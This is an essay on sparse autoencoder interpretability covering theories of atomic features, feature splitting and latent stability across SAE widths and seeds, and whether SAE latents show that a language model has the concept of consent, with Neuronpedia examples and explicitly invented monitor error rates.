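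Many ordinary features are not rich in this sense. In the example of three colours and three shapes, no object is both red and blue, so the theorem doesn't apply, and nine latents with one active at a time can describe the same data as six latents with two active. Richness also fails for any category and its members, since no input activates "labrador" without "dog". If $K$ is at least 2, richness also requires infinitely many activation vectors, because finitely many vectors always lie on finitely many lines. This idealisation is probably harmless, since Hillar and Sommer need only finite samples. The requirement that every combination occur is a more serious limitation, because many properties of language exclude or imply one another.

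The rule that directions must stay apart also excludes some other dictionaries by definition. A dictionary with latents for "tree", "sidewalk" and their sum breaks the rule whenever $K$ is at least 2, because those three directions can cancel. Someone might reasonably want a separate latent for a very common combination, but the theorem does not compare the atoms with such a dictionary.

### What an undersized dictionary recovers

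If a model has atoms, it probably has more of them than any current SAE has latents. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle, about dictionaries that are too small to be exact. As an SAE gets wider, it should recover more atoms, starting with those most common in its training text.

Suppose a dictionary has room for $m$ atoms, uses the right $K$ and has a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. Let $p_i$ be the proportion of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these proportions for all atoms except the $m$ most common. The dictionary must contain a latent close to atom $i$ if

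$$p_i\ \ge\ C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The theorem assumes that no two atoms always occur together and that their activations vary enough. Roughly, an atom is safe if it is much more common than everything the dictionary has to leave out.

This guarantee is weak, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If the frequency of the $i$th most common atom falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width. The constant $C$ in their proof is a bigger problem because it is more than $10^{3000}$ when $K=32$, so the condition holds only if the dictionary leaves out practically nothing. The constant is this large because of how the proof works, not how SAEs behave, and in their simulations SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. But with such a large constant, the theorem does not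 predict what percentage of latents should recur in a real experiment.

A third theorem covers simple families in which a parent atom is always active when one of its two children is. A wide enough dictionary should then have latents that fire on the same inputs as the parent and each child. It need not find the same directions. Suppose a passage activates "dog" at strength 2 and "labrador" at strength 1. Then

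$$2\,d_{\text{dog}}+1\,d_{\text{lab}}\;=\;3\,d_{\text{dog}}+1\,(d_{\text{lab}}-d_{\text{dog}}).$$

Both sides use two latents, which fire on the same passages under either description. But the second latent points towards "labrador" on the left and "labrador minus dog" on the right, so adding it to a model's activity could have different effects. For hierarchies, the theory therefore determines when a latent fires but only partly determines its direction.

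### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector that people use to search for or compare texts. For each model, the researchers trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 90 million vectors. The number of active latents rose with width, from 32 in the narrowest SAEs to 128 in the widest two.

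They expected many latents in a narrow SAE to have a match in every wider one. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a one-to-one match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each wider SAE. By this measure, 72.6% of Gemini latents and 69.4% of Nemotron latents were persistent at a width of 4,096. Matching latents by when they fired instead of by their direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

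| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Persistent with 128 active, Gemini | Persistent with 128 active, Nemotron | Same width, new seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

These results count against the view that widening a dictionary simply replaces broad latents with narrow ones. They are also well above the 30% agreement between seeds that Paulo and Belrose found in a wide dictionary for Llama. The share of persistent latents falls as the width grows from 4,096 to 32,768, but their number rises from 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini, as expected from the recovery principle. But persistence usually drops when the narrow SAE has 128 active latents, so it depends partly on the investigator's choice of sparsity.

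An equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a similarity of $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.707, to each of them, which just passes the lenient 0.7 threshold. A latent for "sidewalktree" in a narrow dictionary could therefore count as matching a latent for "tree" in every wider one. Peng and colleagues partly address this problem by varying the threshold and trying a stricter rule that discards ambiguous matches.

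Between widths of 16,384 and 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was also more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. This fits the recovery principle, but it also has a simpler explanation. An SAE trains on more examples of a common pattern, so it should learn that pattern more reliably whether or not the pattern is an atom.

### Different text and different levels of a hierarchy

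The recovery principle also implies that SAEs trained on different text should share the latents that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia-based datasets and one with no Wikipedia material. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of mixtures. With principal component analysis (PCA), the baseline, at most 15% of directions matched, and usually almost none did.

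The overlap shows that the SAEs didn't simply memorise what was peculiar to one collection of text, though some of the mixtures share datasets. PCA is also a weak baseline, because its directions must be perpendicular and a small change in the data can rotate them when two directions account for similar amounts of variation. Agreement between the two models, Gemini and Nemotron, was lower than agreement within one. In the widest SAEs, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents had a match in the other model whose firing correlated with theirs at 0.7 or more, and about 27,000 had one at 0.5 or more.

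To test hierarchies, they looked for latents that detect the first one or two letters of a word, the continent or country of a city, and the biological groups to which a species belongs. On average, the best latents at every level came from the two widest SAEs. For continents, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because no SAE could reliably detect the continent from the city's name alone. The model may well have had this information, but whether it appeared in the vector depended on the question in the text.

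The theory's most surprising prediction was that a parent latent lost through feature splitting should return in a wider SAE. Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents available for a family of related concepts. If an SAE has one latent for pets, dogs and cats, it learns a general pet latent. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn separate latents for pets, dogs and cats.

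Latents for words beginning with A showed this pattern in Gemini. At a width of 512, one latent fired on 96% of words beginning "ab" and 88% of those beginning "ap". At 2,048, the corresponding latent fired on 24% and 34%, because other latents fired on the rest. At 131,072, a latent for words beginning with A fired on 95% and 93%, and there were also separate latents for the two-letter beginnings.

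But the narrow SAEs in this comparison also had fewer active latents. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents at every width, the A latent no longer disappeared and returned. They suggest that splitting comes mainly from too tight a limit on active latents, which is plausible and would mean that width alone did not bring the A latent back. A realist can welcome this, since a parent latent that never disappears at the right sparsity level looks more like part of the model. But the realist still needs a way to find that level without assuming which latents should appear.

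Peng and colleagues also describe latents from narrow SAEs as "molecules" made of several atoms. One Gemini latent fires on the verb "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and they break it down into separate latents from the widest SAE, which stand in for the atoms. Those latents look pure partly because Peng and colleagues chose them as the standard of purity, so an even wider SAE might break them down too.

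The biggest limit is that the models studied produce embeddings, which are final outputs, so there are no later layers to test for use of the persistent latents. Peng and colleagues propose studying residual streams next. The postulate is also unrealistically exact for properties that vary continuously, such as dates and colours, although they found that small sets of latents can trace out both.

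### Whether splitting ever stops

Dorrell concluded that splitting in wide dictionaries can continue until each activation vector has its own latent, while Peng and colleagues expect it to stop at the atoms. The two predictions rest on different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other.

| | Dorrell's analysis | The atomic theory |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on activity | Penalty on the sum of activations | At most $K$ active latents, whatever their strength |
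| Limit on directions | Length one | Length one, and no combinations that nearly cancel |
| Assumption about the data | None | Exact sums of atoms in varied combinations |
| Very wide dictionary | Can reach one latent per activation vector | Settles on the atoms |
| Category and member | No separate latents at an optimum | Separate latents, given enough width and a suitable $K$ |

The penalty explains the disagreement about hierarchies, because it favors merging "dog" and "labrador" into one latent, as it did with "starts with S" and "short". With a fixed limit of $K$ active latents, merging the two helps only if the freed latent can be used for something else.

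The atomic theory requires a dictionary's directions to be well separated, which rules out memorisation. Two nearly identical questions produce nearly parallel activation vectors, so a dictionary with a latent for each would violate the requirement. But SAE training does not enforce this separation. A TopK SAE with one latent for each activation vector in its training data could in principle reconstruct each one exactly with a single active latent, so its reconstruction error would be at least as low as the atomic dictionary's. The theory explains why a well-separated dictionary might be unique, but not why training should find one at very large widths.

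The experiments are far from that extreme, since even the widest SAE had about 685 training vectors per latent. Dorrell also shows that training has no inferior local optima once a dictionary has about $N^2/2$ latents for $N$ activation vectors, or about $4\times10^{15}$ latents for 90 million vectors. His limit therefore describes what the penalty favours and doesn't predict what anyone will observe in practice.

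Peng and colleagues also found 114,762 parent and child pairs in the widest Gemini SAE, including pairs among "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns". These pairs may not contradict Dorrell's claim that an optimal dictionary has no hierarchies. His result excludes children that are never active without the parent, while Peng and colleagues only required a parent to be active on at least about 70% of the inputs that activate its child. Their SAEs also had no penalty on the sum of activations. Training SAEs with and without this penalty on the same vectors, at the same widths and sparsity levels, would be a fairer test of whether it makes parents disappear.

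### Stable subspaces with unstable directions

Latents that fail to recur are a problem for the atomic theory, unless we can explain what they have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For each latent, they measured the share of the other SAEs that had a latent at least 0.7 similar to it. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

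Automatic descriptions of what the latents responded to were more likely to mention fragments of words for unstable latents and phrases for stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only these descriptions. Switching off stable latents damaged the model's predictions much more than switching off unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents because those were active less often.

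With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed the activation vectors less accurately. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. The random-weight GPT-2 is a better null model than PCA because it shows that the training method alone does not produce this much agreement.

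Individual unstable latents rarely recurred across runs, but together they filled roughly the same space each time. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents in other runs almost as well as for its own. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked about equally well on another.

The shared space has an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of a direction's squared length on average, so only agreement beyond that is evidence of shared structure.

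Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show how the mechanism could work. They built a dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Eight features were active at a time. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed. They also found the plane, but latents for the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

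We would expect this from the uniqueness theorems. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails when two or more of them can be active together. When Gerasimov and colleagues selected examples with only one active unstable latent, they partly recovered the 20 true directions, much as in Hillar and Sommer's case of $k=1$. So the true features existed in this example, but the usual training data and method did not identify them.

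We do not know whether a real model's unstable latents hide true directions in this way. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support one mechanism but do not prove that it explains every unstable latent. A realist can still look for true directions if the model's later layers depend on particular directions within the shared subspace. If those layers depend only on a vector's position in the subspace, and not on any particular set of directions, no set is privileged and the subspace itself is the better candidate for a variable of the model.

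### What compression can select

Peng and colleagues' theorems concern the most economical exact description of a set of vectors, meaning one that uses few directions and keeps the longest code short. They don't refer to what a model does with its activation vectors. They provide the uniqueness conditions that Dennett's account of real patterns lacks.

A pattern realist can accept all of this, because her view allows several equally good patterns but does not require them. She can say that one dictionary compresses best when atoms combine freely, and that several tie when they don't. The theorem's conditions fail for colours and shapes, hierarchies and crowded subspaces, which helps her explain why equally good dictionaries are common there. She can add that someone still had to choose the measure, since counting the longest code favours "tree" and "sidewalk" in cases where the average count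 favours "sidewalktree".

A privileged-variable realist can reply that the purpose matters little if every sensible measure ranks the same dictionary first. This is a good reply for latents that persist across widths, seeds and bodies of text, if many of these turn out to exist in language models as well as embedding models. But the dictionary that compresses best need not contain the variables the model computes with. The imaginary drawing network computes with fifty attributes, but a dictionary of those attributes could compress best only if the network's inputs included enough unfamiliar combinations, such as unicorns.

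Compression and causal evidence could therefore support each other. An investigator could take persistent and non-persistent latents from a language model's residual stream, match them for how often and how strongly they are active, and check which group better predicts the effects of interventions on new text. Gerasimov and colleagues' masking experiment is a start, but switching off a latent shows only that its contribution mattered, not that later layers read that direction rather than another in the same subspace. If persistent latents did better on the stricter test, that would be evidence for the atomic theory that the latents it selects are the model's own variables. If they did no better, they could still be real patterns, but the best way to compress the activation vectors would differ from the way the model uses them.

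## What each view implies for the claim that a model has the concept of consent

Even if researchers knew which variables a language model uses, they would need a standard for deciding whether one of them represents consent. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several standards for what counts as consent, and these classify the same cases differently, so the phrase "the concept of consent" is unclear even before anyone looks inside a model.

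### Two senses of informed consent

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book, Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two meanings in medicine and research. One is autonomous authorisation, which patients give when they intentionally authorise a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's order has assented to it but has not authorised it.

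The other meaning is effective consent, which is consent that satisfies the rules of the relevant institution. Most of these rules govern the person who asks for consent. For example, they may require a doctor to disclose certain risks or wait a day before operating.

Either kind of consent can occur without the other. In one of Faden and Beauchamp's examples, 19-year-old Carol donates a kidney to her twin sister after detailed discussions with her friends and the transplant team. She authorises the operation autonomously, but her consent is not effective because the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is 21. Conversely, a North Carolina statute they describe treats a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not.

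The choice of definition affects how well a latent seems to perform. Suppose a test set has 80 passages on which the two definitions agree, 10 like Carol's case and 10 like the signed form. A latent that tracked effective consent perfectly would score 100% if the testers labelled the passages by that definition, but 80% if they used autonomous authorisation.

Other writers reject parts of this account. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the view that autonomous authorisation is what makes consent to clinical research valid. *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* argues that the two senses are less independent than Faden and Beauchamp think.

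### Whether consent is a state of mind

Philosophers also disagree about what a person has to do to consent. On the mental view, forming the right attitude is enough, such as waiving one's claim that another person not do something. On the behavioural view, the person must also express that attitude, or at least try to.

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines a father watching on a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father cannot reach his son but does not want him to become a thief, so he silently waives his claim. The father has consented on the mental view but not on the behavioural view. Renzo takes a middle position. He thinks full consent requires both the attitude and the other person's sensitivity to it. Without that sensitivity, the consent is defective, and the other person may still owe an apology or an explanation.

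Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, defends a behavioural view but suggests that the law on sexual offences could use two definitions of consent. One would concern a person's willingness and the other their communicated agreement, with heavier penalties for acting without the person's willingness. Schulhofer, in *What Does ‘Consent’ Mean?*, finds little agreement on the question in American criminal law.

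Language models learn from text by people who use "consent" in all these ways. A model might represent willingness, expressed agreement and legal effect separately, or it might represent only a mixture of them. The three occur together in most passages, so we would need unusual cases, like those of Carol and the silent father, to find out which of them a latent tracks.

### Abilities and inner tokens

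"Having" a concept is ambiguous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three main accounts of concepts, which treat them as mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects called Fregean senses. The first two matter most here because they require different evidence about a model.

On an ability account, having the concept of consent means being able to do certain things, such as recognising its instances (PhilArchive). We might add inferring that a patient who has withdrawn consent no longer gives it. On a representation account, a system needs an inner token that stands for consent and takes part in the system's processing. Researchers who study animals often begin with abilities. *Concepts*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, says they ask whether an animal's responses generalise across a category, and sometimes also whether a representation drives those responses.

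A model could have the ability without a single token if it handled medical, sexual and data-use consent by separate mechanisms. It could also have something like a token without the ability, if one latent were reliably active on passages about consent but the model gave poor answers about who had consented. Whether or not we find a latent, then, does not settle whether the model has the ability. Asking the model about cases like Carol's would test the ability directly.

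*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that decoding also does not show whether a model uses information in a "normatively appropriate way". For example, a model might use its representation of consent to decide what to do, yet treat a signature given under threat as permission.

Some accounts combine abilities with representations. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, for example, treats concepts as abilities to produce and use representations (Margolis and Laurence 2019, *Notes to Concepts*). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws on her work to argue that a feature can function as a concept by bringing different descriptions of one thing under a single representation. For consent, researchers can test whether a signature, a nod and the words "go ahead" all lead to the same representation, as they should, and whether a signature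 given under threat does not, as it should not.

### An invented example with two dictionaries

An invented example shows how much can depend on the dictionary. Suppose a body of text consists entirely of passages about consent, of which 50% concern medical consent, 30% sexual consent, 15% consent to data use and 5% consent in general. Let $c$, $m$, $s$ and $d$ be perpendicular unit vectors for consent, medicine, sex and data use. The model's activation vectors for the four kinds of passage are $c+m$, $c+s$, $c+d$ and $c$.

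Dictionary A has one latent for each of the directions $c$, $m$, $s$ and $d$. Dictionary B also has a latent with direction $c$, but its other three have the composed directions

$$\frac{c+m}{\sqrt2},\qquad \frac{c+s}{\sqrt2},\qquad \frac{c+d}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation vector exactly. A uses two latents at strength 1 for a medical passage, whereas B uses one at strength $\sqrt2$. The average sums of activations, which the usual SAE loss penalises, are

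$$\text{A: } 0.95\times2+0.05\times1=1.95,\qquad \text{B: } 0.95\times\sqrt2+0.05\times1\approx1.39.$$

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that activate the latent for consent | 100% | 5% |
| Average number of active latents | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Average sum of activations | 1.95 | 1.39 |
| Bits per passage, one code for all latents together | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Bits per passage, separate code for each latent | 2.49 | 2.78 |

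Training an SAE with this penalty would favour B. Counting bits gives a tie or favours A, depending on the code. A's consent latent is always active, so a separate code needs no bits for it. For the same reason, the latent carries no information in this body of text, and an investigator would need text on other subjects to discover that it concerns consent.

The latent with direction $c$ is active twenty times as often in A as in B, although the model is the same. The dot product of the activation vector with $c$ is 1 on every passage, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this latent's activity in B that the model seldom represents consent. We can get the same number from B by dividing the activations of the three composed latents by $\sqrt2$ and adding the activation of the general latent. A designer can therefore build a monitor for consent from either dictionary, but with B has to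 know which latents to combine.

### When consent and medicine vary separately

The two dictionaries are equally accurate only because the strengths are fixed. Suppose a passage is strongly medical but mentions consent only briefly, so its activation vector is $c+2m$. A rebuilds it with activations of 1 and 2. B would need a negative amount of its general latent, which an SAE doesn't allow. Its closest reconstruction is $1.5c+1.5m$, with a squared error of 0.5. B also fails on a medical passage unrelated to consent. Its best reconstruction of $m$ is $0.5c+0.5m$, so a monitor that used the "medical consent" latent could raise a false alarm.

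Exact reconstruction therefore favours A when the strengths of consent and medicine vary independently, but the SAE loss may still favour B. If each strength is 1 or 2 with equal probability, B's mean squared error on medical passages is 0.125 and A's is zero, but B's activations sum to 2.19 on average, compared with 3 for A. With the best possible activations for each dictionary, B has the lower loss when the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is above about 0.16.

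Varying the strengths also removes one obstacle to applying the uniqueness theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. When the strengths are fixed, every medical passage lies on a single line, so the data don't meet the theorem's richness condition. These passages can fill part of a plane if the strengths vary independently, though the theorem would still require other combinations, such as medicine and data use without consent.

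### If the model has its own variables

According to privileged-variable realism, a model has the concept of consent if one of its own variables represents consent. If it has only separate variables for medical consent, sexual consent and so on, it does not have the concept, even if an investigator might find a general latent useful.

Suppose two networks produce the activation vectors in the invented example but differ in the next layer. The first has a neuron that computes $x\cdot c$ and raises the probability of the word "permission". The second has a separate neuron for each kind of passage. Its medical neuron computes

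$$\max(0,\;x\cdot c+x\cdot m-1),$$

which is 1 for medical consent and 0 for the other three kinds. The two networks raise the probability of "permission" equally on all four kinds of passage. Now replace the activation vector with $2m$, which contains no consent at all. The first network's neuron gives 0, but the second network's medical neuron gives 1. A realist would say that the first network has a general consent variable at this point and the second does not.

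If researchers could establish such a variable in a language model, they could rely on it more than on an ordinary latent. A monitor would read the same quantity that the model's later layers read, which would be a reason to expect the monitor to work in new contexts. If the variable stayed at zero, it would probably not be affecting the output. A written rule could refer to the variable itself and would not need changing whenever someone trained a new dictionary.

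Current latents do not support these inferences. Absorption can keep a general latent at zero, and a model could respect or violate consent without having a consent variable.

A critic can object that nobody knows how to certify a variable as the model's own, so a developer could give that status to any convenient latent. Realists can reply that their claim is testable, because the latent should recur across dictionaries and later layers should use it. This is a good research programme, but a monitor in use today has to be justified by its measured error rates. Even a unique variable might represent effective consent. A monitor meant to detect autonomous authorisation would then be wrong about every patient who signed a form without understanding it.

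### If features are real patterns

A pattern realist can accept A's general latent and B's composed ones as equally real. She would say the model has a concept of consent if its activity on some stated data contains a real pattern involving consent. The claim is false if the pattern disappears on new text, if interventions do not have the predicted effects, or if a network with random weights does equally well. She would say "a concept" rather than "the concept" unless one pattern clearly served the purpose best.

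She can borrow a point from Faden and Beauchamp, who recommend asking "to do what?" when someone calls a patient incompetent, since a patient may understand a simple procedure but not a complicated one. Similarly, a latent may be good enough to find passages about consent in medical records but not to decide whether a particular patient has consented.

Faden and Beauchamp also compare sets of consent rules. Other things being equal, one set is better if it leads to more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer genuine ones and accepts fewer decisions that were not autonomous. They do not set a minimum percentage, because they see no rational way to choose one. We can likewise compare monitors in the invented example by their mistakes. Suppose a person must review every conversation about consent. Of 1,000 such conversations, a monitor that uses only B's general latent would send 50 for review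 and miss 950. A monitor that uses all four of B's latents would miss none. To count false alarms, we would also need conversations on other subjects.

People responsible for safety may worry that this view makes the facts depend too much on the investigator. Whether a hospital's AI system takes account of a patient's refusal should not depend on what anyone wants to know. A company could also choose the text, the error limit and the purpose that make its monitor look best.

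The pattern realist can reply that once a regulator has fixed the task, the test text and the acceptable error, the monitor's miss rate is a fact that the company cannot change by redescribing its aims. Whether the system ignored a refusal is also a fact about its behaviour, which we can check without a dictionary of features.

This reply addresses the problem of the company choosing a flattering test, provided that someone independent sets the terms in advance. But it gives no guarantee about unforeseen cases. A developer would need more than a pattern in test data to show that a model will never disregard consent. Privileged variables might help provide that guarantee, but the need for a guarantee is not evidence that such variables exist.

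### If "consent" is the interpreter's gloss

A content deflationist would divide the claim into a description of a mechanism and a label. The model computes a certain quantity from its input, and changing that quantity changes the output in a certain way. The label "consent" is a gloss in Egan's sense. It is apt if it helps to explain something the model can do, such as distinguishing patients who have agreed from those who have not. It is a poor label if the model cannot do this, or if "words beginning with *cons*" explains the latent's behaviour better. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the model really has the concept.

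A deflationist designing a monitor would specify the direction and the threshold, write down a definition of consent, and measure how often the monitor agrees with that definition. A written rule would also have to define consent, because on this view nothing inside the model can settle what the word means. If the monitor were moved from a clinic to a shopping website, the designer would repeat the measurement, because a different label might fit the same mechanism there.

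A monitor is supposed to catch a model's mistakes about consent, and a written definition of consent can provide the standard for what counts as a mistake, even if the model's internal states have no everyday content of their own. We judge a smoke alarm in the same way, by the job we gave it. We can say it has made a mistake when steam sets it off, without attributing to it any belief about fire.

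That is enough to count a monitor's errors, but it explains less about why they occur. On Shea's account, the cause could be an internal state that misrepresents consent. A deflationist can describe the cause that way as part of the gloss, but has to explain the errors by the mechanism and its circumstances.

### Consent latents in public dictionaries

Public dictionaries contain latents with "consent" in their labels. Neuronpedia, a searchable website of more than 50 million latents and other vectors, has a page for each one. The page shows one or more automatic labels, the proportion of tokens on which the latent is active, and the tokens that its direction would most promote if it acted directly on the model's output. The examples below come from Gemma Scope dictionaries for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Each dictionary has 16,384 latents except the one containing latent 106546, which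 has 131,072 and was trained on the instruction-tuned 9B model.

| Latent | Model and layer | Automatic label, shortened | Some of the tokens it promotes | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia 2359 | 9B, layer 1 | The term "consent", ethical approval | consent, insure, bonded | 0.565% |
| Neuronpedia 106546 | 9B, layer 9 | Lack of consent or permission in relationships | consulted, consultation, consent | 0.155% |
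| Neuronpedia 15291 | 9B, layer 10 | Non-consensual relationships, sexual violence | No clear theme | 0.438% |
| Neuronpedia 15521 | 9B, layer 20 | Informed consent in studies | clinical, researcher, participant | 0.584% |
| Neuronpedia 7529 | 2B, layer 17 | Age restrictions, parental consent | underage, age, adult | 0.167% |
| Neuronpedia 6655 | 2B, layer 21 | The concept of "consent" in law and health | Cons, Kons, Constellation | 0.096% |
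| Neuronpedia 2049 | 2B, layer 24 | User consent, personal data | cookies, tracking | 0.224% |

Many of these labels combine consent with a context, as in dictionary B. But the latents come from different models and layers, so they do not show that any one dictionary divides consent this way or lacks a general consent latent. Several labels also concern the absence of consent. A latent that is active on "she refused consent" may be working correctly, but a rule that allowed an action whenever that latent was active would be dangerous.

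The labels are not always reliable. The layer 21 latent has the most promising label, yet "Kons" and "Constellation" suggest that spelling accounts for at least part of what it does. Neuronpedia gives three labels for a layer 16 latent in the 2B model: consent and approvals, words followed by prepositions or conjunctions, and "Indian surname, Tour, Lord, Michigan". It is active on about one token in 79.

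Neuronpedia gives the label "consent" to a latent from a transcoder, a related kind of dictionary that imitates what a layer computes. The latent is active on one token in 64, but the word is far rarer than that in ordinary text, so the label can describe only a small part of the latent's activity. Neuronpedia also lists a latent for "express consent or permission" in a dictionary of about 262,000 latents for Gemma 3. This latent is active so rarely that its frequency rounds to 0.000%, and "Consent" is among the tokens that its direction most suppresses. Another latent, in an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on an earlier Gemma model, has a label about willingness and consent, but on Neuronpedia the tokens it most promotes are nearly all place names such as "bandung" and "ibiza".

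Such mismatches are a reason to be cautious about Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, which describes a feature as a detector that lights up whenever the AI recognises a specific concept. They do not prove that a label is wrong, because a latent in an early or middle layer may affect the output through later layers, and the list of promoted tokens leaves out those effects.

A latent may also represent consent only as part of a broader category. *SAFER* (2025) examines a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. One of its latents is labelled "harmful or unsafe content", and the automatic explanation mentions respect, consent and safety. A developer who used that latent to monitor consent might find that it responds equally to insults.

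### A claim that someone can check

Naming a collection such as Gemma Scope is not enough to identify a latent. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page offers SAEs at four widths, from about 16,000 to 1 million latents, and several sparsity levels. "The model has the concept of consent" could become the following claim, which uses a real latent but invented results:

> Latent 15521 belongs to the Gemma Scope SAE for the residual stream after layer 20 of the base Gemma 2 9B model. This SAE has 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 68. The latent's activation exceeds a stated threshold in 92% of conversations in which a patient autonomously authorises a procedure, and in 3% of those in which no patient does. These rates come from 2,000 English hospital conversations that nobody used to choose the latent or the threshold. The purpose is to select conversations for a person to review.

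Other researchers could refute this claim by repeating the measurement on the same kind of conversation. To claim also that the model uses the latent's direction, the researchers would have to state an intervention and its predicted effect. To call the latent the model's consent variable, a privileged-variable realist would also have to show that it recurs in other dictionaries and that no rival explains the interventions' effects equally well.

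The claim should include the purpose because the purpose determines which mistakes matter. Suppose that patients authorise a procedure in 100 out of 10,000 conversations. At the invented error rates, the latent would select 92 of these and 297 others. A reviewer could read all 389 conversations and discard most of them. If a hospital used the same latent to decide when a procedure could go ahead, it would approve 297 procedures that no patient had authorised.
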